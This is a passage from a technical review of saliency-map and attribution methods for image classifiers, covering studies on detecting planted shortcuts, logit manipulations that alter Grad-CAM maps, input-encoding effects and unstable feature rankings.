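|---|---|---|
| Known shortcut | Shortcut model's map for an image with the shortcut, and a map that marks only the shortcut | The method finds the shortcut |
| Cause for concern | Shortcut model's and clean model's maps for an image without the shortcut | The map gives no hint of the fault |
| False alarm | Clean model's and shortcut model's maps for an image with the shortcut | The map looks equally suspicious for a model that ignores the shortcut |

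The second measure represents the engineer's situation, because someone who doesn't know about the tag may look only at X-rays without one.

| Shortcut and measure | Vanilla gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, known shortcut | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Tag, cause for concern | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Tag, false alarm | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
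| Blur, known shortcut | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Blur, cause for concern | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.64 |
| Blur, false alarm | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.51 |

*Average similarity of maps for the bone-age networks, from Adebayo and colleagues.*

When an X-ray contained the tag, all four methods marked it fairly well. Guided Backpropagation did best, but it also had the highest false-alarm score, as expected of a method that partly redraws the image.

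A highlighted tag is still weak evidence that the network relies on it. Adebayo and colleagues also compared the clean model's maps with a map of the tag alone. For the vanilla gradient on bone age, the similarity was 0.56, not far below the shortcut model's 0.65. On the dog photographs, it was 0.76 for the clean model and 0.71 for the shortcut model, so the maps matched the tag slightly better when the network did not rely on it.

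The maps failed to mark the blur when it was present. Even a perfect map would have been hard to interpret here, because it would mark the whole background without showing which feature of it mattered.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret than Adebayo and colleagues suggest when they conclude that the maps do not reveal an unknown tag. On their scale, a score of 0.37 means that the two models' maps were only weakly similar, so the maps did change. The tag may not be the cause, since two clean models trained from different random starting weights may also produce different maps. The engineer also has only one network and nothing to compare it with. It would take an experiment with people to show whether a person would notice anything odd in a single map.

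### Two hundred people and a dog classifier

Adebayo and colleagues ran such an experiment with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. They randomly assigned the participants to two groups and told only one group about possible shortcuts. The participants looked at a dog-breed classifier, rated how likely they were to recommend it for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave their reasons.

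Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps and others saw only the predictions. Two other kinds of explanation did not use saliency maps. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept, such as floppy ears or a tag, that the user defines with example images. The other kind listed the training images that most influenced a prediction.

| Explanation | Clean model, not told | Clean model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
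|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

*Median recommendation from 1 to 5, by whether participants had been told about possible shortcuts, from Adebayo and colleagues.*

Participants who had not been told about shortcuts did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever kind of explanation they used. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV users conclusively rejected them. TCAV has an advantage here because someone has to name the tag as a concept before the method can test it.

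SmoothGrad may still have made people more hesitant about the faulty model. Among people who were not warned about shortcuts, the median rating for that model was 3 with SmoothGrad and 4 with no explanation, while both groups gave the clean model a 4. But a median of 3 is the middle of the scale and would not keep the model out of use. Warning people about shortcuts did not lower the SmoothGrad rating any further.

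### A detector that sees more than people do

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the similarity measures were at fault. They built an artificial example with simple shapes and a planted stripe, and scored three sets of maps they had made up. Maps that marked exactly the right places scored 1.000 on the known-shortcut measure, and maps of random noise scored 0.965. A map that marks only the stripe is dark nearly everywhere, which may be why so many maps resemble it. Adebayo and colleagues had found almost no similarity between random images, so the two teams probably applied SSIM differently.

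Cardozo and colleagues proposed to replace the human viewer with a second network, a detector that sees one map and guesses whether it came from a shortcut model. For each shortcut they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean ones. The detector learned from the maps of 70 models of each kind, and they tested it on the maps of the remaining 30. For a perfect detector, the average loss in bits would be

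$$1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two kinds of model produce indistinguishable maps and 1 if their maps never overlap. Real detectors were rarely good enough for this formula to hold, so the score they report is plain accuracy, with 50% for guessing.

They used integrated gradients on two datasets of simple shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes. The shortcut was a small square in a corner, a vertical stripe, or noise over the whole image.

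| Shortcut | dSprites, all images | dSprites, other classes without the shortcut | 3dshapes, all images | 3dshapes, other classes without the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Stripe | 83% | 69% | 99.6% | 99.7% |
| Noise | 72% | 61% | 98.7% | 98.4% |

*Accuracy of a detector that sees one integrated gradients map, from Cardozo and colleagues.*

The most surprising results are in the columns for other classes, where the images contained no shortcut and belonged to classes that the shortcut did not predict. Cardozo and colleagues acknowledge that a person would see nothing suspicious in maps of these images. In their artificial example, even the ideal maps of such images gave a detector no clue, and its accuracy was 49%. The detector for real maps must therefore have used something other than a highlighted stripe. Training on altered images may leave faint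 traces throughout a network's maps.

This is consistent with the experiment with people. Cardozo and colleagues show that the maps contain information about the fault, but the participants could not extract it. Their detector also had an advantage that the engineer lacks, because it was trained on 140 models with known labels, half of which had exactly the shortcut it had to detect.

### Finding a trigger that is in plain sight

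In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) made the task easier by using only images in which the shortcut was visible. They planted triggers in a network by pasting a small picture into one of every 3,000 training images and changing the label. After training, a smiley emoji anywhere in a photograph made the network classify the photograph as "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

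They then applied 16 attribution methods to 100 photographs with such a patch, using a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. They scored each map by its correlation with the true outline of the patch, and compared the methods with an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods, including the vanilla gradient and LIME, did slightly better than it on average. LIME hides random combinations of image regions and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

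An earlier scoring of this test used the average distance between a map and the true outline, and a blank map did better than every method except occlusion. This comparison can be unfair because the patch measured 64 by 64 pixels in an image of 224 by 224, or about 8.2% of the area, so a blank map has an average error of only 0.082. A map with a score of 1 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else has a larger error, 0.092, even though it shows the patch clearly and correlates perfectly with the true outline. The edge detector is therefore a more informative comparison than the blank map.

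Even a method that passed this test would be of limited use to the engineer. As Casper and colleagues point out, a person who already has images with the trigger can simply look at how the network classifies them. If the available images don't contain the trigger, no map of them can highlight it. Casper and colleagues therefore also tested methods that generate new images to provoke a particular prediction. These methods didn't need examples of the trigger, but they also often failed to make it recognisable.

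### Guessing a network's accuracy from its maps

A saliency map might still help people judge a network in general, even one with no planted fault. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) tested this with 166 people, nearly all of them graduates in information or communication technology. Each person saw maps from only one of three methods (Grad-CAM, Guided Backpropagation or LIME), and the network was a standard ResNet-50.

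For each of 12 ImageNet classes, participants saw three photographs with their maps and estimated how often the network classified that class correctly. They then predicted which of six more photographs of the class, shown without maps, the network would get right.

| Method | Average error in estimated accuracy | Wrong predictions about single images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 18.1 points | 37% |
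| Guided Backpropagation | 20.3 points | 39% |
| LIME | 21.3 points | 40% |

*Performance of people who saw one kind of map, from Kares and colleagues.*

Grad-CAM users gave the best accuracy estimates, but by only two or three points. Their lead over Guided Backpropagation users in predicting whether the model classified individual images correctly was not statistically significant. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show that any of the maps helped. A pretrained ResNet-50 classifies most ImageNet photographs correctly, so someone who ignored the maps and always answered "correct" might have made fewer mistakes than the participants did.

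Although their performance differed, the three groups trusted the maps and the network about equally and were equally satisfied with the explanations. People's ratings were also a poor guide to the network when students preferred the smoothed maps of Bhusal and colleagues' less accurate networks.

Mathematical scores were no better as a guide. Guided Backpropagation had the best value on four of seven measures, including deletion and localisation. With Grad-CAM and LIME, people were worse at estimating accuracy for the classes whose maps were more stable. This result is weak evidence, since it rests on 12 classes and the statistical model accounted for differences between people but not for other differences between classes. Still, Kares and colleagues found no sign that more stable maps helped people understand the network.

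### What robustness training could change

The networks in these experiments were trained in the ordinary way, which Adebayo and colleagues mention as a possible reason for some of their odder results, citing Shah and colleagues' comparison with robust models. Any conclusion about how robust models would do on the same tests is therefore an inference.

Robustness training would probably help with images that contain the tag. In BlockMNIST, adversarial training removed the vanilla gradient from the irrelevant block. A clean robust model might also leave an irrelevant tag unmarked, which would reduce false alarms.

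Adversarial training would probably not help with X-rays that have no tag. A robust model that relies on the tag could produce a steady map of the finger bones for every untagged X-ray, and the engineer would see no sign of that reliance. Adversarial training might even remove a clue, because feature leakage might make a standard model's gradient highlight the empty corner where the tag usually sits. Less leakage would make the map more accurate for that X-ray but less useful for discovering that the model relies on the tag.

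The training objective wouldn't discourage reliance on the tag either. White letters on a dark background can differ from it by 200 or more of the 255 brightness levels, and an attack that may change each pixel by only 8 levels can't erase them. The tag is therefore a stable feature, and a network that uses it can have a low loss on every attacked image. Blur might be different, because an attack could partly disguise it by adding fine detail to the background.

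### Robust models and backgrounds

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) tested directly whether adversarial training changes reliance on shortcuts, though with backgrounds in photographs instead of tags in X-rays. In *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, they compared 20 adversarially trained ResNets with standard ones. Half of the robust models had trained against attacks limited in how much they could change each pixel ($\ell_\infty$), and half against attacks limited in the total length of the change ($\ell_2$).

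One test used Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. In training, 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. The researchers kept each network's features fixed, trained a new final layer on these images, and measured how much accuracy fell when the background did not match. Accuracy fell more for all ten $\ell_2$ models and six of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models than for the standard model.

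A second test replaced the background of each ImageNet photograph with either one from the same class or a random one. Nine of the ten $\ell_2$ models and five of the ten $\ell_\infty$ models lost more accuracy from the random backgrounds than the standard models did. The $\ell_2$ ResNet-50 trained with the strongest attacks had a relative loss of 18.9%, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50.

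Robust models are less accurate to begin with, which could distort such comparisons, so Moayeri and colleagues also compared each model's accuracy with its own accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When noise or blur was added to whole images, robust models kept about the same share of their accuracy as standard models. They kept a smaller share than standard models on photographs of household objects in unusual places and positions. This fits with robust models relying more on backgrounds, although the unusual positions may also have contributed.

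Their explanation starts from a linear model with weights $\theta$. An attack of size $\epsilon$ can move the model's output by at most

$$\epsilon\,\|\theta\|_q, \qquad \frac{1}{p} + \frac{1}{q} = 1$$

where $p$ is the norm that limits the attack. Suppose the correct output is $s$, and both a genuine feature and a shortcut equal $s$ in the training data. The model can put all its weight on the genuine feature, $\theta = (1, 0)$, or divide it equally, $\theta = (0.5, 0.5)$. Under an $\ell_2$ attack, the output can move by $\epsilon$ in the first case and by only $0.71\epsilon$ in the second, so using the shortcut makes the model more robust. Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, it can move by $\epsilon$ in both cases, and the shortcut brings no advantage.

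This changes if the shortcut is large. If it equals $3s$, the model can rely on it alone with a weight of 1/3, so an $\ell_\infty$ attack moves the output by only $\epsilon/3$. A bright hospital tag is large in this sense, while the signs of bone age are subtle. In theory, then, even $\ell_\infty$ training could increase reliance on a tag, but nobody appears to have tested this on the X-rays.

A shortcut can also make a network look more robust than it is. Moayeri and colleagues slightly tinted the CIFAR-10 images, mostly red for five classes and mostly green for the other five. The more reliably the tint predicted the class, the more accurate a standard network was under attack, as long as the test images had the same tints.

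Adversarial training sometimes reduces a model's reliance on a shortcut instead of increasing it. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, studied linear classifiers on artificial data with one genuine feature and one shortcut. They varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label and how easily each feature separated the two classes. When the shortcut agreed only moderately often, training with small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations reduced reliance on it for many combinations of features. When it agreed almost always, such training helped only if the genuine feature separated the classes more easily than the shortcut did.

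The planted tag belongs to the unfavourable case because it is easy to recognise and appeared in only one class. However, Wang and colleagues have results only for inputs made of two numbers, which do not show how a deep network would behave on X-rays. Neither study tested attribution regularisation or a larger learning rate.

### Using a robust model to find shortcuts

Robust models can also help people find shortcuts in other networks. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 because its individual units often respond to things people can name, such as water or a bird's head. For each of 232 ImageNet classes, they picked the five penultimate-layer units that contributed most to the class's logit.

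Crowd workers then saw the five images that activated a unit most, with a heatmap of where it responded, and versions of those images altered to activate the unit even more. The altered versions resolved some ambiguous heatmaps. One heatmap covered both a cougar and some wires, and the altered image showed that the unit responded to the wires. Five workers judged whether each unit's feature belonged to the object itself, to a separate object or to the background.

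By majority vote, 160 of the 1,160 units responded to something other than the object, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one such unit. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five units responded to something else. Singla and Feizi present these units as a tool for examining standard models, but they are also among the robust model's most important features, so the robust model relied partly on shortcuts. This count alone does not show whether it did so more than a standard model.

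To test a standard ResNet-50, they added mild noise to the regions the units had marked. Without the noise, the network classified 95.4% of the selected photographs of drakes correctly. Noise on any of the shortcut regions, such as the water, lowered accuracy by at least 41.5 percentage points, while noise on any part of the bird lowered it by at most 4.6.

People using this method don't have to guess the shortcut in advance, which is why it succeeds where the maps in the X-ray study failed. They look at many images that share a feature, and a direct test on the network confirms what they find. But the robust model must have learned the shortcut too, and Singla and Feizi expect the method to miss features that have no particular place in the image. Background blur might be one of them.

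Another way to avoid examining one image at a time is to build a classifier that shows what it has learned about a whole class. *Attri-Net* (2024) describes such a model for chest X-rays. The researchers planted the text "CXR-ROOM1" in images of patients with an enlarged heart, and it was clearly legible in the model's picture of that class. It was also faintly visible in the picture for fluid in the lungs, which often occurs with an enlarged heart. After training with additional guidance, the model relied less on the text. An engineer can't apply this approach to a finished ResNet-50 because it requires a different kind of network from the start.

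## Models that predict alike and yield different maps

Two networks can give every image the same probabilities and still have completely different saliency maps, so an engineer can't infer a network's maps from its predictions, however many images they check. Someone can create this difference by altering the logits or the way the network encodes images. Ordinary retraining has a similar effect when several features carry the same information.

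### The same addition to every logit

The softmax function depends only on the differences between logits. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, use this to show that a logit's gradient can take almost any form without affecting the predictions. Let $g$ be any smooth function of the image, and add $g(x)$ to the logit $S_k(x)$ of every class. The new probability of class $c$ is

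$$\frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{S_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

so it hasn't changed. The new gradient of the logit is

$$\nabla(S_c+g) = \nabla S_c + \nabla g$$

For example, suppose an image has two pixels and the logits are $2x_1$ for cat and 0 for dog. At (1, 1) the logits are 2 and 0, and the probability of cat is 88%. The vanilla gradient of the cat logit is (2, 0), which marks only the first pixel. Adding $g = 5x_2$ to both logits makes them 7 and 5 and leaves the probability of cat at 88%. But the gradient becomes (2, 5), so the second pixel is now the brightest in the map, although changing it cannot alter any probability. Integrated gradients of the cat logit, with a black baseline, also change from (2, 0) to (2, 5).

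The new map is still correct about the cat logit, which rises when the second pixel gets brighter. It is misleading only as an explanation of the prediction, because the dog logit rises by the same amount.

The signs of scores are equally arbitrary, as *Beyond Softmax* (2025) points out. If a feature has weights of 3 for cat and 1 for dog, it appears to be evidence for both. Weights of 1 and −1 give the same probabilities but make the feature appear to be evidence against dog.

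### A Grad-CAM map moved to the corner

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, tried this on VGG-19, a network trained on ImageNet. They added the same term to every logit:

$$t = 10\sum_k A^k_{00}$$

where $A^k_{00}$ is the value in the top left cell of feature map $k$ in the last pooling layer. Every probability stayed the same. In their example photographs, the Grad-CAM maps computed from logits moved to the upper left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog.

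The usual Grad-CAM formula averages the slopes over all the cells of a feature map, so the added term raises the weight of every feature map equally. The map should then brighten wherever the feature maps are active, not just in the corner. Lerma and Lucas may have used a different implementation, because their result, a bright corner alone, would fit a version that gives each cell its own slope, as HiResCAM does. With either formula, the added term changes the map without changing the predictions.

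They warn that someone could put such a network in a public repository, where users could not detect the change from its outputs. Unlike a planted shortcut, the highlighted corner has no influence on the prediction, so a user who looked for a fault there would find none. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) considers an attacker who instead trains a network to produce misleading maps without changing its decisions.

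### Maps of probabilities and of differences

One remedy is to compute the map from the probability of the class instead of its logit. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that the Grad-CAM map then becomes, before the final ReLU,

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = P_c\sum_{k\neq c} P_k\,\big(E_c^{\text{pre}} - E_k^{\text{pre}}\big)$$

where $E_k^{\text{pre}}$ is the map computed from the logit of class $k$. Anything added to all the logits cancels inside the brackets. The vanilla gradient follows the same rule. In the two-pixel example it is 0.88 × 0.12 × [(2, 5) − (0, 5)], or about (0.21, 0), which again marks only the first pixel. The maps that Lerma and Lucas computed from probabilities did not change either.

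However, these maps fade as the network becomes more confident. If the probability of cat is 99.9%, the factor in front of the brackets is only about 0.001. Rescaling the heatmap makes the pattern visible again, but an average over many images would give almost no weight to the confident predictions. In an earlier paper, *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities but allow an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, including Grad-CAM, the method they later tricked. They also suggest log-probabilities, but these would remove only the factor $P_c$, which is already close to 1 for a confident prediction, so the map would still fade.

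Subtracting one class's map from another's avoids both problems. Setpal and Liu (2026), in *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, do this with HiResCAM maps $\mathcal{A}_k$, whose cells add up to the logit if the last layer is linear and has no constant term. Their ContrastiveCAM for classes $k$ and $k'$ is $C_{k,k'} = \mathcal{A}_k - \mathcal{A}_{k'}$, and these differences determine the probability exactly:

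$$P_k = \Big(\sum_{k'} \exp\big(-\textstyle\sum_{i,j}(C_{k,k'})_{ij}\big)\Big)^{-1}$$

The result is unique only with respect to changes that all the classes share. If two networks differ only in that one's cat map is higher by 1 in one cell and lower by 1 in another, they give the same cat logit and the same probabilities, but subtracting the dog map from the cat map gives a different map for each network.

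### Which training objectives depend on the addition

Cross-entropy is $-\log P_y$, where $y$ is the correct class, so adding $g$ to every logit does not change it. Lerma and Lucas note that their altered VGG-19, if trained from scratch with the same starting weights as the original, would end up with the same weights.

Adversarial training uses the same loss on altered images, so $g$ cancels there too. The search for the worst alteration follows the gradient of this loss, which doesn't contain $\nabla g$. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026), which uses a robust classifier to guide an image generator, states that the gradients of such classifiers resist arbitrary manipulation because the attack in training depends on them. The proof above shows that this is false for the gradient of a logit.

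Even the gradient of the loss can change greatly while the loss barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret add a fine ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, to the loss. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $m = 10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, but its slope can change by 10. The adversarial objective hardly restricts the ripple, because the highest loss near an image also changes by at most 0.001. A limit on curvature would restrict it, since the ripple's curvature reaches 100,000.

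Attribution penalties differ in whether they depend on $g$:

| Training | What the objective contains | Does adding $g$ change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | The loss on altered images | No |
| IG-NORM and IG-SUM-NORM | The loss and its integrated gradients | No |
| Spatial alignment | Gradients of two logits | Yes |
| Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency | Grad-CAM maps, normally of a logit | Yes |
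| Yang and colleagues' penalty | The gradient of a quantity that combines all the logits | Yes |

A "yes" in the last column can be a disadvantage, because training can then lower the penalty by changing the map alone. Spatial alignment, for example, rewards a model when the correct class's gradient resembles the image more than the strongest rival's gradient does. Suppose the image is (1, 0) and the gradients are (0, 1) for the correct class and (0, −1) for the rival. Neither resembles the image, and the penalty is 0.69. Adding $x_1 - x_2$ to every logit changes the gradients to (1, 0) and (1, −2). The correct class's gradient now matches the image, and the penalty falls to 0.45. The probabilities are unchanged and the prediction still depends only on the second pixel, but the correct class's map now marks only the first pixel.

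Setpal and Liu raise the same objection to penalties that push a logit-based map out of the background. Their loss uses ContrastiveCAMs, so a shared addition cannot lower it. It takes the absolute value of each background cell's contribution and counts it against the correct class, so the background can never help the network reduce its loss. The method needs an object mask for every training image, although a rough one from another model is often enough. Right for the Right Reasons, an older penalty they cite, uses gradients of log-probabilities, so shared additions don't affect it either.

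Some measures of stability also depend on $g$. Relative Output Stability divides by the change in the logits, so two networks with identical probabilities can get different scores. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured the gradient of a log-probability, where $g$ cancels, so their results do not show that the gradient of a logit is steady.

### Why gradients still look meaningful

If a logit's gradient could be almost anything, it is puzzling that it so often marks the object in the photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret's explanation is that a classifier contains an implicit model of what images look like. They treat each logit as the logarithm of a density that still has to be scaled:

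$$p(x, i) = \frac{e^{S_i(x)}}{Z}$$

Here $p(x,i)$ is how likely image $x$ is to occur together with class $i$, and $Z$ is a constant that makes the total equal 1. Dividing by the sum over all classes gives the softmax probabilities again. If the classes are equally common, then

$$\nabla \log p(x \mid i) = \nabla S_i(x)$$

The gradient of the cat logit therefore points towards images that are more typical of cats under this implicit density. Adding $g$ makes some images more plausible and others less so, by the same factor for every class, so it changes the gradients without changing the classification.

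Srinivas and Fleuret's hypothesis is that gradients look meaningful when the implicit density resembles the real distribution of images. To test it, they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with a technique called score matching. It adds a penalty based on

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathrm{trace}\big(\nabla^2 \log p(x)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\nabla\log p(x)\|^2\Big]$$

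which is low when real images lie near peaks of the density, where the slope is small and the surface curves downwards. They trained a second network with the curvature term reversed, to make the density worse, and a third with a simple penalty on the size of the logit's gradient.

To see what each density contained, they started from random inputs and changed them step by step to raise a class's logit. They then used a separate classifier to check whether the results looked like that class.

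| Training | Accuracy | Generated images recognised as the intended class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| Reversed score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| Score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| Penalty on the gradient | 76.6% | 80.1% |

*Results on CIFAR-100, from Srinivas and Fleuret.*

They also replaced the pixels that each map scored lowest with the image's average value and measured how far accuracy fell. It fell least for score matching and the gradient penalty, and most for the reversed version. The order was similar when they used all four sets of maps to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. The gradients of two other networks therefore identified its unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This suggests that the better-looking maps partly reflect what is in the photographs, whichever network is classifying them.

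The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. The gradient penalty produced more recognisable images than score matching, although it is not designed to fit a density. The ordinary network's implicit density was higher for noisy images than for real ones. Srinivas and Fleuret also don't know why ordinary training would align the density with real images. They advise against using logit gradients for interpretation, but say that anyone who does should use them only for networks trained with score matching or a gradient penalty. Joint energy-based models, which *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) studies, train one network both to classify images and to model their distribution. The second task depends on $g$, so training constrains $g$, which classification alone leaves free.

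The way networks are trained is another reason why a large $g$ rarely arises by accident. For each training image, gradient descent changes a class's output weights in proportion to the class's probability, after subtracting 1 if the class is correct. If the probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the first class is correct, these factors are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to zero. The average of the output weights over all the classes therefore stays where it started, except that the usual penalty on large weights shrinks it. When this average is small, a logit's gradient is close to the gradient of its average difference from the other logits, which does bear on the prediction. Someone could still produce a large $g$ by editing the network on purpose.

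### Robust models and plausible images

Robust models have what researchers call perceptually aligned gradients, which resemble features people notice. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* explains them geometrically. Realistic images form a thin surface, or manifold, within the space of all possible pixel arrangements. A small step along this surface leads to another realistic image, while a small step away from it only adds noise.

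For very small noise $u$, the output changes by about $\nabla f \cdot u$. If the noise has the same spread $\sigma$ in every direction, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|\nabla f\|^2$. The part of the noise pointing away from the surface contributes $\sigma^2\|\nabla_{\text{off}} f\|^2$, where $\nabla_{\text{off}} f$ is the corresponding part of the gradient. To first order, this part of the noise therefore has no effect on the output exactly when the gradient lies along the surface.

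Robustness training penalises slopes in all directions, but the classifier needs those along the surface to tell the classes apart, so the others should shrink first. Experiments with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were consistent with this. As the training became stronger, sensitivity to noise away from the surface fell while sensitivity along it stayed roughly constant. The gradients also came to resemble those of a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Beyond a certain strength, the networks became insensitive along the surface too, and both accuracy and the resemblance declined.

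The networks in this theory output probabilities, so the theory does not involve $g$. The gradients of its ideal classifier highlight only the parts of the image that carry information about the label. Background counts as irrelevant only if it is statistically independent of the label, so a hospital tag that predicts the diagnosis would count as relevant, and a perceptually aligned gradient can still highlight such a shortcut.

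*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses the gradients of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to search for realistic changes to an image that would alter a prediction.

### Changing what zero means

A programmer can store a black pixel as 0 and a white one as 1, or use −1 for black and 0 for white. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, show that this choice can change a saliency map even when the network compensates for it perfectly. A unit in the first layer computes $w \cdot x + b$. If every image shifts by the same amount $m$, replacing the constant $b$ with $b - w \cdot m$ gives

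$$w\cdot(x+m) + b - w\cdot m = w\cdot x + b$$

All later layers receive the same numbers as before, so every logit, probability and gradient is the same.

A network that computes $2x_1 + x_2$ outputs 1.8 for an image with a bright first pixel and a black second one, (0.9, 0). Gradient times input, a simple attribution that multiplies each slope by its pixel's value, gives scores of 1.8 and 0. In the second encoding, the image is (−0.1, −1) and the network's constant term becomes 3, so the output is still 1.8. The scores are now −0.2 and −1, and the black pixel's score is the larger in magnitude.

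Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also give the two models different scores, because zero stands for a black picture in the first case and a white one in the second. A black baseline solves the problem for this shift, but not if $m$ is itself a picture, such as a checkerboard. The lowest pixel value then no longer corresponds to black everywhere, and the checkerboard appears in the map.

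| Method | Same shift for every pixel | Picture added to every image |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient, Guided Backpropagation | Same map | Same map |
| PatternAttribution | Same map | Same map |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | Same map | Different map |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different map | Different map |
| Gradient times input, basic LRP | Different map | Different map |

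*Effect of shifting the inputs of a network that compensates for the shift, from Kindermans and colleagues.*

PatternAttribution estimates how the inputs vary with the output across the dataset, and adding a constant does not change that variation. SmoothGrad has the same weakness as the method it averages.

Kindermans and colleagues tested all this on handwritten digits with a network that was 98.3% accurate. They also chose a shift that would produce a particular map. For gradient times input, the scores match a target map $\hat{s}$ if

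$$m = \frac{\hat{s}}{\nabla f(x)} - x$$

with the division done pixel by pixel. They used a drawing of a cat as the target and limited the shift to 0.3 per pixel so that the digit stayed visible. The cat then appeared in the map for the digit, and also in the maps from integrated gradients with either baseline.

For integrated gradients, the problem lies in the choice of baseline. Shifting the baseline together with the images restores the original map, but the user has to know how the data were prepared, and Kindermans and colleagues have no general rule for finding a suitable baseline. The problem also arises without an attacker, since many programs subtract the average colour from photographs, so that zero stands for that colour instead of black.

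Adversarial training does not favour one encoding over another. Shifting all the images leaves the distances between them unchanged, so each altered image has a counterpart in the shifted encoding with the same loss. Spatial alignment depends on the encoding because it compares the gradient with the pixel values. When black is −1 and white is 0, it rewards large negative gradients on black pixels, whereas under the usual encoding it rewards gradients of zero on those pixels.

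### Rankings that reverse after retraining

In the cases so far, someone deliberately built an equivalent network. Training the same kind of model twice can also yield two models that predict almost equally well but rely on different features. If a tumour's perimeter and area rise and fall together, one model may use mostly the perimeter and the other mostly the area.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Let $\varphi_j(f)$ be the importance of feature $j$ to model $f$, for example its average absolute SHAP value, a measure based on Shapley values. A ranking is faithful to $f$ if it places $j$ above $k$ whenever $\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f)$. It is stable if it is the same for every retrained model. It is complete if, for every pair of features, it places one above the other.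 This property is unrelated to the completeness of integrated gradients.

Suppose training can produce two models, $f$ and $f'$, with

$$\varphi_j(f) > \varphi_k(f) \quad\text{and}\quad \varphi_k(f') > \varphi_j(f')$$

A complete ranking must place one feature first, say $j$. If the ranking is stable, it also places $j$ first for $f'$. But a ranking faithful to $f'$ must place $k$ first, which is a contradiction.

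The proof is short because it needs few steps beyond its assumption. Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption holds whenever two correlated features play the same role in the data and the training procedure favours neither. The features are then equally likely to rank in either order, so any fixed order is wrong for half the models. The same steps apply to two regions in the saliency map of one photograph if two trained networks rank those regions in opposite orders.

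How often two correlated features swap order also depends on how much they differ in importance. Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models, which combine many small decision trees, on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements. The largest perimeter and the largest area had a correlation of 0.98, and their order reversed 48% of the time. Average area and the average number of concave points had a correlation of 0.82, but their order reversed only 2% of the time because one clearly mattered more than the other.

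### How often rankings reverse

Caraker and colleagues then trained 20 XGBoost models, each with a different random seed, on each of 77 public datasets. They called a dataset unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, more than 10% of the models disagreed with the majority about which feature ranked higher. Of the 77 datasets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

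They regard 68% as a lower bound, because 20 models are often too few to reveal a pair that is only slightly unstable. However, a single pair is enough for a dataset to count towards the 68%, and large datasets have many pairs. By their calculation, a pair for which only 5% of models would disagree in the long run has a 7.5% chance of exceeding the threshold. Among 20 such pairs, if independent, at least one would exceed it 79% of the time. Real pairs are not independent, but this effect could account for part of the 68% and part of the difference between small and large datasets.

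The survey covered only decision trees, and each tree used random subsets of the rows and features. When Caraker and colleagues removed this randomness, every seed gave the same XGBoost model and the same ranking. New training data could still change the ranking.

For neural networks, the evidence comes mainly from 20 small networks trained on the breast cancer data. The order was unstable for 380 of the 435 pairs of features (87%), compared with 37% for XGBoost. The method for estimating SHAP values in neural networks is random, so Caraker and colleagues repeated it 20 times on a single network. Only 11% of the pairs were unstable across these runs, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks or their test data. For XGBoost, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23% when all the models used the same test set.

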